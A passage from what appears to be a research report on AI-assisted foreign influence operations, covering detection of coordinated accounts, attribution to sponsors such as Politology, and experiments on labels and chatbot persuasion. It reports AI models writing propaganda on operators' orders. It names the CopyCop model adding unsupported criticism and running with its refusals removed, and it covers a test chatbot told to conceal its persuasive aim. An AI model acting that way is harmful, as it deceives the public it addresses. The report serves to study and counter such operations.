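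Dawkins and colleagues cite evidence that detectors can wrongly flag some groups, including people with different language skills, more often than others. This is a serious problem for cross-border work, where many genuine users write in their second language.

### Leaked instructions on the CopyCop sites

Operators' mistakes provide much stronger evidence than style. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in CopyCop, a network that imitates news outlets and spreads stories for Storm-1516, the operation linked to the Talarico video. They used a language model to search the articles for traces of an operator's exchange with an AI, and it found some on 50 of the 84 sites.

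The AI commented on its task in 115 articles, for example by noting that the original article did not mention President Macron. It introduced itself as a specialist in another 81, often with "over 30 years of experience". A further 42 contained stray English. One article included a complete checklist in which the AI reported how it had followed ten instructions. These included rewriting an existing article in French, leaving out other media, condemning Macron and Zelenskyy, and speaking well of Putin. Another instruction was to focus on France's economic problems if the source article mentioned them. The source did not mention them, but the AI reported adding some economic criticism anyway.

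The checklist comes about as close to proving AI use as text can, and it also reveals the operator's aims. The other cases are less certain because nobody checked the counts by hand and stray English can come from a website template. The flagged articles make up only 9 per cent of the collection, but articles without a leak may also be AI-written. Operators who save money by not having anyone check the text also leave the AI's notes in it.

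Icard and colleagues also compared the articles with 2,385 from the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. About 10 per cent of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspaper articles. Quotations appeared in 11 per cent of the CopyCop sentences and 32 per cent of the newspaper sentences. The low share of quotations fits the instruction to leave out other media. But a human propagandist who copied and pasted could produce both patterns, so they support the case for AI without proving it.

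The researchers used a rewriting test to identify the model. When a language model rewrites a text, it tends to change AI-written text less than human text. Insikt Group, a team of threat researchers, had already suspected three models based on Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download. All three changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles. So did two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and one of them showed the largest gap. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the newspaper articles, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear difference. The results are therefore consistent with Llama 3 but can't single it out. Knowing the model would also not identify the sponsor.

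### From shared actions to a network of accounts

Investigators can look for coordination without knowing who or what wrote the posts. The methods assume that genuine users act independently and so behave alike only to a limited extent, as *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains. A typical analysis has five steps:

1. List what each account did and when, including the links, hashtags and wording it posted and the posts it shared.
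2. Connect any two accounts that did the same thing, usually within a set time. For example, *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a study of propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, that connected accounts if they had retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance.
3. Give each connection a weight, which is higher if the two accounts matched often, closely in time or on something unusual.
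4. Remove the weak connections and look for groups of accounts that still have many strong ones.
5. Examine the accounts in each group for other similarities, such as creation dates, names and profile photos.

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) linked accounts by their identities, images, hashtag sequences, retweets and timing. They found networks in cases ranging from the Hong Kong protests to cryptocurrency manipulation. A shared creation date is weak evidence alone, since thousands of people may join a platform on the same day. It is stronger evidence if 40 accounts created on one day also keep posting the same obscure links.

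The weights matter because two strangers will often share the same popular video. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, start from a formula that researchers developed to study scientists who write papers together:

**weight between two accounts = sum of 1 ÷ (number of accounts that shared the item − 1), over every item both shared**

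If only three accounts post a link, it adds 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, to the weight between each pair. If 10,001 accounts post a video, it adds 1 ÷ 10,000, so two accounts would need to share 5,000 such videos to gain the same weight as from that one link. The researchers then reduce the weight as the time between the two posts grows.

Analysts can still find some operations through simple signals, such as repeated wording. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, the data firm Vox Harbor analysed more than 628,000 Telegram messages and found identical phrases on several channels within a short time, according to Reuters' *Coordinated Telegram posts push pro-Orban narratives on eve of Hungary vote* (2026). This pattern is consistent with a centrally run campaign, but it could also occur if like-minded channels were copying the same sources. Much of the material in the Hungarian channels did come from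 a few Russian-linked ones.

### Clusters without a campaign

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested how well such methods identify the accounts in 26 known operations. It measured success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) and recall (the share of the operation's accounts that the software flags). Looking at accounts that reposted the same posts gave the best result, a median of 0.62. If precision and recall were both 0.62, 38 of every 100 flagged accounts would not belong to the operation, and the software would miss 38 of every 100 accounts that do.

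That beat the best earlier method, which had a median of 0.39, although the two evaluations were not identical. But the researchers had told their software how many accounts to look for, which an investigator facing a new operation wouldn't know. The 26 operations had also already been found, and operations that nobody has caught may hide their timing better.

The software also found unusually dense clusters almost everywhere, whether or not they were related to the operation. In ten tests where the theory predicted that the operation would be undetectable, the software found a statistically significant cluster every time, but none matched the operation better than a random selection of accounts would have. Fans watching the same match or people reacting to the same news can form a dense cluster without any organiser. A network diagram showing a dense cluster is therefore weak evidence of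 a campaign unless the investigator has also worked out how much similarity to expect from independent users.

That expectation varies with the assumptions behind it. Under the simplest assumption, which treated nearly any similarity in timing as suspicious, the theory classed 84 per cent of cases as easy to detect. That fell to 36 per cent when the researchers allowed for people independently responding to the same viral post.

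Small operations are especially hard to find in a large crowd. For one standard test, and groups that are small relative to the population, the relationship is roughly:

**signal needed = square root of the number of accounts ÷ number of accounts in the operation**

The signal is how much more closely the operation's accounts act together than independent accounts would, measured in units of ordinary random variation. Detecting an operation with 1,000 accounts among a million requires a signal of about 1, while detecting one with 100 accounts requires a signal of about 10. In theory, combining four independent and equally strong kinds of evidence halves the signal needed. The gain was smaller in the real data because most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds of action.

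### When every account has its own words

A person running 20 fake accounts used to have to either post the same text from each, which is easy to spot, or write 20 versions. AI can write those versions at almost no cost. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how this affects detection by adding invented campaigns to real data from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign used 5 to 20 fake channels to spread fictional claims among ordinary posts.

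The table shows the probability that a detector rated a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector looked for | Campaigns with that feature | Campaigns without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Simultaneous posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than chance |

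Software that compared the meaning of posts did far better. It turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers even if they share no words. It distinguished the genuine channels from every campaign that posted its message frequently, including campaigns that used AI translation to write half their posts in Russian and half in English.

Quieter campaigns with vaguer claims were much harder to detect. The scores were still high, at 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels was fake. In the hardest case, catching 8 of 10 fake channels meant wrongly flagging about 17 per cent of the genuine ones, or roughly 30 channels. This included about 30 per cent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, compared with 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli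 ones. Some of the groups were tiny, so the percentages are rough. The pattern makes sense, though, because channels that relay the same sources will resemble one another even without coordination.

Detection may become harder still if ordinary people let AI write their posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI wrote everything, and every detector failed. The genuine channels in the simulation resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did, so the campaigns no longer stood out. However, all the simulated channels used the same model, and real users would presumably use several.

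There is less evidence on how real operations have changed. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, compared tweets from a seven-hour period around a US presidential debate in 2016 and another in 2024. Original posts rose from 59 to 93 per cent of the total, and retweets fell from 40 per cent to almost none. Within groups of posts with similar meanings, the average overlap in wording fell from 0.99 to 0.27. Overlap is the number of different words two posts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

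Cho and Yoon's study can't show how influence operations changed, even though the differences look like a switch from copying to AI writing, because the two sets of tweets are not comparable. The 1,063 tweets from 2016 came from the Internet Research Agency, whereas the 132,923 from 2024 were general election tweets not tied to any known operation. One of the 2024 groups consisted of posts about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris, which thousands of people would have described in their own words. Cho and Yoon don't claim that AI caused the differences, and they warn that the two sets were collected using different methods.

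Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* is a better guide because the contractor applied one method to pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts of each kind each year. Over the period, the accounts halved their number of posts and posted more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went silent for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep, and the median pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six. The contractor's analysts inferred the use of AI from changes like these but did not observe it directly.

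Accounts that post less and more slowly should be harder to find, as they were in the Telegram experiment. But in 2026 these accounts were still mostly passing on other people's material, and only 10 per cent of their posts contained original content. Iannucci and colleagues got their best results by analysing reposts, and AI can't disguise reposting by changing the wording. Still, Two Six Technologies may have missed the accounts that had changed most. Its models had an average recall of 83 per cent, and its definition excluded accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine.

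### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine accounts. It would flag 950 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so about 91 per cent of the flagged accounts would be genuine.

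| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All accounts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, or about 9 per cent, are fake. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would remove more than ten genuine accounts for every fake one. Yet the detector correctly classifies about 99 per cent of all accounts. A detector that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 99.9 per cent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when fakes are rare.

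Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of real and fake examples, which hides this problem. On 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts, the same detector would flag 950 fakes and only 10 genuine users, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Modzelewski and colleagues also used evenly divided samples, so the 74 to 98 per cent accuracy they report is not the chance that a flagged post on a real platform is AI-written.

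Catching more fakes would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, which would still be about 9 per cent if the detector found all 1,000. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent. Running a second, equally good check on the flagged accounts instead would raise it to about 90 per cent, provided the two checks made unrelated mistakes. This is hard to achieve because a channel that relays a news agency's stories will probably match others in both wording and links. A detector is therefore more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for deciding which to remove.

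### What AI companies see at the drafting stage

An AI company can see the requests used to generate posts, which matters most when every account has its own wording. X had only the finished posts, but OpenAI could see that a single prompt produced the six Rybar tweets and that the supposedly American complaints about data centres began as instructions in Chinese.

Icard and colleagues note that researchers studying published text usually can't see the operator's instructions to the model. The CopyCop checklist was a rare exception. An AI company has the instructions for every request to its own service, and could act before a post appears.

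However, a suspicious request does not prove that there is a campaign. Advertisers ask for many versions of a message, and novelists ask for characters with strong opinions. Dawkins and colleagues used commercial models to generate a large number of fake political posts for legitimate research. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users has the same problem with false alarms as a social media platform, and it can't tell whether anyone posted the text unless it searches for it. The platform has the posting times, logins and links between accounts, but not the requests made to the chatbot.

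If an operator runs its own AI model, outsiders normally can't see the prompts. Insikt Group thinks CopyCop ran copies of Llama 3 on its own machines, with the usual refusals removed. Outsiders know about its prompts only because its websites published them by mistake.

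## How an operation is traced to its sponsor

Attributing a network of coordinated accounts means establishing both who runs it and who is paying, because identifying the operator doesn't reveal the sponsor. Investigators usually connect accounts and websites to one another, then to an operator, then to the organisation the operator works for, and finally to whoever commissioned the work. Many investigations stop before they reach the sponsor.

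| What investigators connect | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and sites to one another | Shared hosting, tracking codes, registration dates, identical text | Unrelated sites often share a server, and a copied web page can carry the original's tracking code |
| Accounts and sites to an operator | Page-administrator locations, email addresses, payment details, the language of prompts | Operators can disguise their location, give false names or hire people in other countries |
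| The operator to an organisation | Company records, leaked staff lists, what operators tell a chatbot about their job | Someone can use a company's name without permission, and freelancers may not know whom they work for |
| The organisation to its sponsor | Contracts, budgets, payments, orders | Cash leaves little trace, and people who share a government's views can look as if they take its orders |

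One shared technical feature is seldom enough to link a website to a sponsor. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, examine the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group. It shares an internet address with about 1,700 other sites, most of which presumably have nothing to do with him. They also describe how analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for websites that RT and Sputnik were using to get around the EU's 2022 ban, counting a site only if it matched at least two technical indicators, such as an internet address and a Google Analytics tracking code.

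Locations can be even more misleading. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a campaign run by freelance social media managers in Mali, Nigeria, South Africa and five other African countries, probably on behalf of people in Russia. They spent about $107,300 on Facebook and Instagram ads, mostly in dollars, rand and naira. Anyone judging by the freelancers' locations or the currencies would have concluded that the campaign was African. Meta inferred that the freelancers were centrally directed because they ran nearly identical ads within two days of one another and used the same odd spellings, such as "4ng0la", to get past its filters. Meta thinks they did not know who the sponsor was.

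### The Central African radio operation

In 2026, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence networks, obtained two invoices that helped identify a Russian operator in the Central African Republic. They were for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, at a little over €20 a month each. The billing address was a building with tourist flats in Madrid, and one invoice was in the name of a man who had recently worked at the French embassy in Bangui. Media outlets tied to Politology, the Russian influence organisation, had been running a smear campaign against him.

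The name and address were false leads, but investigators compared the email addresses with other online accounts and identified Artur Tevosyan as the user and as Politology's coordinator in the country. One email address contained a pun on the name of the poet Arthur Rimbaud, which Tevosyan had also used as a pseudonym in a Russian ultra-nationalist publication.

All Eyes on Wagner gave this information to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of accounts that had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic. Anthropic concluded that the operator working with Radio Lengo Songo was Politology's local media coordinator. It doesn't name the operator, but the description fits Tevosyan. The companies' account records are evidence separate from the invoices, although both companies knew from the tip whom to look for.

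The evidence that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, controls Politology is less varied. It comes mainly from internal documents that the African newspaper *The Continent* obtained and a group of news organisations analysed. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) dates the takeover to December 2023. Anthropic's report repeats the assessment that the SVR took control in late 2023 but gives no new evidence, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

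Radio Lengo Songo dismissed an earlier investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, as "false allegations". Forbidden Stories' later investigation, *Propaganda Machine*, reports that the leaked documents name the station as a key player and include a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, partly to finance the station. This is good evidence that the Russians planned to fund it, though only a receipt or bank record could show that the money arrived.

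Such records may not exist for much of the work. Yalike-Ngonzo, a Central African journalist who wrote for the operation and later exposed it, told IStories (2024) that he never signed a contract. At his peak he earned 500,000 CFA francs (€766) a month, which he collected in cash at a Wagner base. A search of financial records would probably have missed the payments he described. According to PPLAAF's *Russian Disinformation Methods in the Central African Republic*, the man who recruited him gave his name only as "Micha". Forbidden Stories later identified him as Mikhail Prudnikov, a central figure in the organisation.

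### Manuel Godsin

The investigation of Manuel Godsin, the invented expert with a Norwegian doctorate, began with a lead from Meta. Meta had found a network of Facebook pages aimed at African countries. In a statement quoted by ADF Magazine, it says it shared its information with OpenAI, which then investigated independently. OpenAI matched the output of one ChatGPT account to content on the pages and to articles on African news sites.

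A few of the pages listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One page about Kenya was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it from an unrelated supplier, so its early records might identify the seller rather than the people behind the campaign. The prompts were more revealing. The ChatGPT user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in instructions and feedback in Russian, which the user said came from a manager. Someone working alone would have little reason to invent a manager when using a chatbot, so this is fairly good evidence of an organisation, though OpenAI does not name one.

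Searches of Norwegian records showed that Godsin was almost certainly invented, but not who invented him. OpenAI could not find him in a library or a research register, which was only suggestive, since a real researcher might be missing from both. Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026) describes a follow-up by Code for Africa, a data-journalism organisation, which also asked the University of Oslo about Godsin's supposed master's degree in international crisis management. The university replied that it offered no such programme and had no record of a student called Godsin. His supposed employer's website gave a founding date of 2022, but its domain dated from 2025 and its email address did not work.

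Code for Africa found that the St Petersburg man in Godsin's photo appears to be real. But the operators could have copied the picture from his online profile without his knowledge, so the photo is not evidence that he took part.

The evidence for a particular sponsor is weaker still. Code for Africa found that several Godsin articles appeared within days of pieces on the same subjects by African Initiative, a Russian state-funded news agency. In March 2025 the agency reported that South Africa's ambassador had 72 hours to leave the United States, and a Godsin article about the ambassador appeared two days later. But many people who write about foreign affairs would comment on a story like that.

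Vanguard treats another article as a "smoking gun" because the Strategic Culture Foundation, a website that the US government has linked to Russia, republished it word for word. But the website republished it two weeks after it appeared in South Africa, when anyone could have copied it. This shows that the people who run the website found the article useful, but not that they commissioned it. Vanguard's headline calls Godsin "Kremlin-linked", but the evidence supports only the conclusion that the campaign probably came from Russia.

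Payment records might take the investigation further. Another news site, *The South African*, had labelled its Godsin article as partner content, but later removed it and promised tighter control over "paid content". If somebody paid for the article, the site's accounts could identify the payer, or at least an intermediary.

### The campaign for Konstantin Rudnev

OpenAI considers it very likely that parts of the campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev in Argentina originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and likely that others came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The operators created six fake Argentine news pages on Facebook over two days in October 2025. Three listed administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, and a fourth listed administrators in Pakistan and Uruguay. One of these pages claimed to have an editorial office in Argentina.

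The operators' prompts show that these scattered users were working together. The user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI links to a for-hire actor, asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions that required daily progress reports. A Russian-speaking user asked it to translate another set of instructions, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. The Russian speakers therefore seem to have been directing at least some of the hired work.

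OpenAI did not identify a client. Rudnev's supporters are the obvious suspects because nearly all the content concerned his case. Some of the Russian-language accounts also produced material promoting women's groups, with mentions of yoga and shamanism. Press reports have described such activities as recruitment tactics for Rudnev's alleged cult, but OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were. Asking who benefits can suggest a suspect, but a relative, a follower acting alone or an organised group could each have wanted the same articles.

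The use of Russian is also poor evidence of a link to the Russian government. OpenAI reports no connection between the campaign defending Rudnev and the one described in the leaked documents that Forbidden Stories analysed. It would be easy to link them because the documents list payments of up to $2,500 to journalists or media outlets in Argentina.

### What "high confidence" means

Investigators often describe how sure they are with phrases such as "likely" or "high confidence", but organisations use these phrases differently. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of several scales, a claim with a 70 per cent chance of being true would rate "medium" in STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats, but "high confidence" on a scale used by Microsoft. OpenAI attaches no percentages to "likely" and "very likely" in the Godsin and Argentine cases.

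A confidence level also applies only to a particular claim. *Umbrae Ex Machina* (Graphika, 2026) identified 44 apparently fake reporters and experts who promoted Russian interests, mostly in African media. Graphika had high confidence that 38 of them were invented, but only medium confidence about the other six, partly because some shared a name with a real expert. These ratings cover only whether the people are fake, not who created them.

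Uncertainty grows as an investigation moves from accounts to a sponsor. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure of each of the four connections, assuming the earlier ones are correct. The chance that all four are correct is:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66, or 66 per cent**

An investigator could therefore be very sure who ran a group of accounts and much less sure who commissioned the work.

Governments can also be involved to different degrees. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. An operation is "state-encouraged" if outsiders run it and the government encourages them as a matter of policy. It is "state-shaped" if the government gives some support, such as informal coordination, and "state-coordinated" if the government organises the outsiders and helps them with technology or tactics. It is "state-ordered" if the outsiders act on the government's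 behalf and under its command. If the leaked documents about the SVR are accurate, Politology is at least state-ordered.

Smith and colleagues tested their method on a 2023 campaign that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. They had no payment records or internal documents, but were more than 80 per cent confident that the campaign was somewhere between state-shaped and state-coordinated by Russia, partly because its messages matched Russian state messaging. That match adds little evidence, because the analysts had used it to select the messages. The coordinated posting, and instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia, are better evidence.

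### Why the AI model does not identify the sponsor

Investigators can sometimes work out which model wrote a text, but many unrelated people use the same models. The country a model comes from doesn't reveal the sponsor's country either. Evidence from Icard and colleagues suggests that the Russian CopyCop network used American and French models.

Operators also use models from more than one company. The Godsin operator used Google's Gemini for images as well as ChatGPT, and the user linked to Chinese law enforcement described using locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. Anthropic says that in cyber operations, technical sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because individuals can now do work that used to require a well-resourced team. The same is probably true of influence operations, where a small firm can produce fluent text in 20 languages.

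The account used to reach a model can be much more informative than the model itself, because it may come with an email address, a payment method and months of prompts. The users behind the three Iranian operations that Anthropic investigated hid their locations, but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Their documents carried their institutions' branding, and public sources confirmed the roles of some of the people involved.

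Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists the use of open-source models among the few improvements in the network's methods. This change may be important for attribution, because when an operation uses such models, no AI company holds the kind of evidence that connected the user in Pakistan to the Russian speakers.

### Who makes attributions, and why

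Companies, governments and independent researchers see different evidence and have different reasons to publish it.

| Who investigates | What they can see | What may influence them | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and social media companies | Prompts, logins and payments on their own services | Their reputation, and relations with customers and governments | Published posts and web addresses, but rarely account data |
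| Governments | Intercepted messages, informants, and company data obtained by warrant | Diplomacy, domestic politics, and the need to protect sources | Public technical reports, but not secret evidence |
| Researchers and journalists | Public data, leaks and tips | Funding, publicity, business interests, and the risk of lawsuits or reprisals | Often the websites and methods, but not always the leaks |

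Companies usually have the best view of an operator at work, but outsiders have to take much of the companies' reasoning on trust. Smith and colleagues complain that social media companies announce attributions without the technical data behind them. Meta publishes some technical indicators, which let other investigators look for the same websites, but neither Meta nor an AI company can publish users' private data as freely.

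Governments may know much more than they disclose. Le Rubicon's *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (2025) explains that France began revealing details of cyberattacks in 2012 but for years avoided naming the states behind them, while the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands started naming them. A government's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has no suspect. Smith and colleagues note that politicians may also make an accusation on weaker evidence if it suits their strategy.

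France published its technical analysis of Storm-1516 separately from its diplomatic accusation. In May 2025 VIGINUM, the government agency that monitors foreign interference online, published a report on 77 of the group's operations. In a statement issued the same day, *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry accused Russia of creating the group. Readers can examine the agency's reasoning without relying on the ministry's wording.

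VIGINUM can also classify a campaign as foreign interference without first proving who paid for it. In March 2026 it found a network of websites and accounts attacking La France Insoumise, a left-wing opposition party, before municipal elections. According to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*, four of the sites shared technical features, and accounts that appeared inauthentic promoted them on four platforms. VIGINUM concluded that the campaign met its criteria for foreign digital interference. The agency exposed an attack on the government's opponents, which is some reassurance about its independence. In an interview with IRIS (2026), a French think tank, Anne-Sophie Dhiver attributed two of the four foreign operations against those elections to known pro-Russian groups.

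Independent researchers can connect evidence from several companies and name a suspect without a government's permission. But they have interests too. Graphika sells its analysis to governments, and Meta supported its study of fake African experts. Smith and colleagues wrote their report for a NATO-accredited centre and a Ukrainian government one, and Ukraine is at war with the country they accuse. The findings aren't wrong because of these interests, but it becomes more important that others can check the evidence, and readers have to give contact details to get Graphika's full report.

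### Disputed and revised attributions

Researchers still describe the organisation behind Storm-1516 differently. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) call it a reported offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, while DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, refers to a public attribution to Russia's military intelligence. Both could be right if people from the old agency now work under military direction. Evidence of an operation's origins may not show who commands it now, and vice versa.

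The Turkish company BBS denies any part in the Malaysian platform. Anthropic published web addresses and fake accounts from the operation and says it found clear links to BBS. It does not say what the links are, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

Meta, by contrast, explained its reasons when it updated an attribution in 2025. It had removed its first Iranian network in 2018 and kept finding others that resembled it. In the update, it attributed the whole series, known as Endless Mayfly, to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group that the United States has sanctioned for being owned or controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

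In early 2024 the operators tried to hide by moving many of their websites from one set of internet addresses to another, but moving them at the same time made it obvious to Meta that they belonged together. The newer sites also shared a rare combination of tracking tags, software plugins and page footers. Meta traced these features to an Iranian web designer who had operated a core part of the original network, and found a technical connection between the designer and websites aimed at the 2024 US election. Other researchers can check the shared features, but the link to IUVM also depends on internal evidence that only Meta can see.

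## What labels and warnings do for the audience

Once investigators know or suspect who is behind some content, a platform or government can tell the people who see it. It can label the source, show which country an account posts from, correct a false claim, or teach people in advance how propaganda works. Most studies of these measures recorded whether people believed a claim, shared a post or kept posting, not whether the content changed their opinions. Two 2026 experiments with chatbots did measure opinions, and only one found a disclosure that reduced persuasion.

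### A Chinese label on an American chatbot

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate a chatbot for three rounds. They told 181 participants that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and 222 that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's initial view. The topic was either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

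Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Before the debate, people who expected a Chinese model rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation less honest and well-meaning, but just as competent. This distrust hardly showed during the debate. Only 10 of participants' 1,209 replies disparaged the chatbot or its origin, with about equal frequency in the two groups.

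The sample is small for this question. Liu and colleagues could only rule out differences between the labels larger than 0.28 standard deviations, or roughly 5 points, which is half of the whole shift. They could easily have failed to detect the effect of a label that made the chatbot a quarter less persuasive. But they excluded 40 people who could not remember the chatbot's name or country, so participants overlooking the label can't explain the result.

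The experiment also tested a mild form of foreign influence. Participants read a description of a company that didn't mention a government and praised the model as being at the forefront of its country's technology. China had no obvious stake in either topic. Someone who learned that the Chinese government ran a chatbot arguing about Taiwan would have much more reason to be suspicious. Liu and colleagues contrast their result with a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which chatbots became less persuasive when people thought the chatbots had a partisan bias.

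### Revealing what the chatbot is for

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether people resist a chatbot more when they know what it is trying to do. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. All participants read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim.

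| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98 per cent of each group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, so making it bigger would not have helped.

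Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported tougher penalties for it. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People might object to a chatbot instructed to conceal its purpose even if they would have tolerated an openly persuasive one.

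About half of the effect remained even with this unusually frank disclosure. The reduction might be smaller in practice if people got used to such notices and stopped reading them, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test. It might also be larger if people refused to talk to the chatbot, whereas participants had to complete two exchanges.

The two experiments used different countries, topics and models, so together they are weak evidence that motive matters but nationality doesn't. Neither told participants that a foreign government was trying to change their minds, which is the disclosure that would matter most for cross-border campaigns.

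### Article 50 and operators who will not comply

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on it in July. The article requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, the kind of disclosure that made no difference in the UK experiment. Providers must also mark AI-generated output so that software can recognise it, although the Commission gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

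Organisations that use AI to publish have duties too. They must label deepfakes and any AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, the duty to label text covers only text published without human review or editorial control. A Russian state newsroom whose staff edit Claude's drafts could therefore argue that its articles need no label.

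None of these duties requires a chatbot to reveal that it is trying to persuade someone. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but it does not cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same principle to chatbots. They say regulators would need to be able to audit these disclosures, because a campaign could lie about its aims.

A domestic party or a charity might comply with such a rule, but a covert operator would not, because naming the sponsor would end the deception and honestly stating the aim could halve the chatbot's persuasive effect. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that Article 50 applies to businesses outside the EU whose AI output reaches users there, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But a regulator has to identify someone to fine, and many investigations never identify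 the sponsor. Operators who run their own models can also leave out the machine-readable marks.

Disclosing AI use may make people trust honest users less. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that that person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An aid agency that labels its AI-translated leaflets could lose readers' trust, while a fake news site that labels nothing avoids that loss.

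### Labels on state media

A platform can label a state broadcaster without the broadcaster's cooperation. YouTube began labelling them in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* tested Twitter's label in May 2022 on 2,555 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of false claims from state media on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 1.92 without a label and 1.96 with one, a difference that chance could explain. It made no difference whether the label named China, Serbia or no country.

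Most people had not noticed the tags, which were in small grey text under the account name. Depending on the version, only 15 to 31 per cent correctly recalled what they had seen, although 84 per cent could pick out a tweet they had read. Some may also have misunderstood the term "state media". A third of participants said they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately, and an exploratory analysis suggested that the tag made these participants more inclined to believe the false claims.

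*Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2024) found that Facebook's labels reduced engagement with Russian and Chinese pages if people noticed the labels and disliked the country. For a country that people liked, such as Canada, a label could increase engagement. The study combined two randomised experiments with data on real engagement before and after the labels appeared. *Look Who's Watching* (2021), an analysis of 8,071 YouTube comments, also found that a label's effect depended on what the audience already preferred, presumably because regular viewers of RT know who runs it and don't mind.

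Noticing matters so much because the overall benefit of a label is a product of several shares:

**reduction in persuasion = share of messages labelled × share of people who notice × reduction among those who notice**

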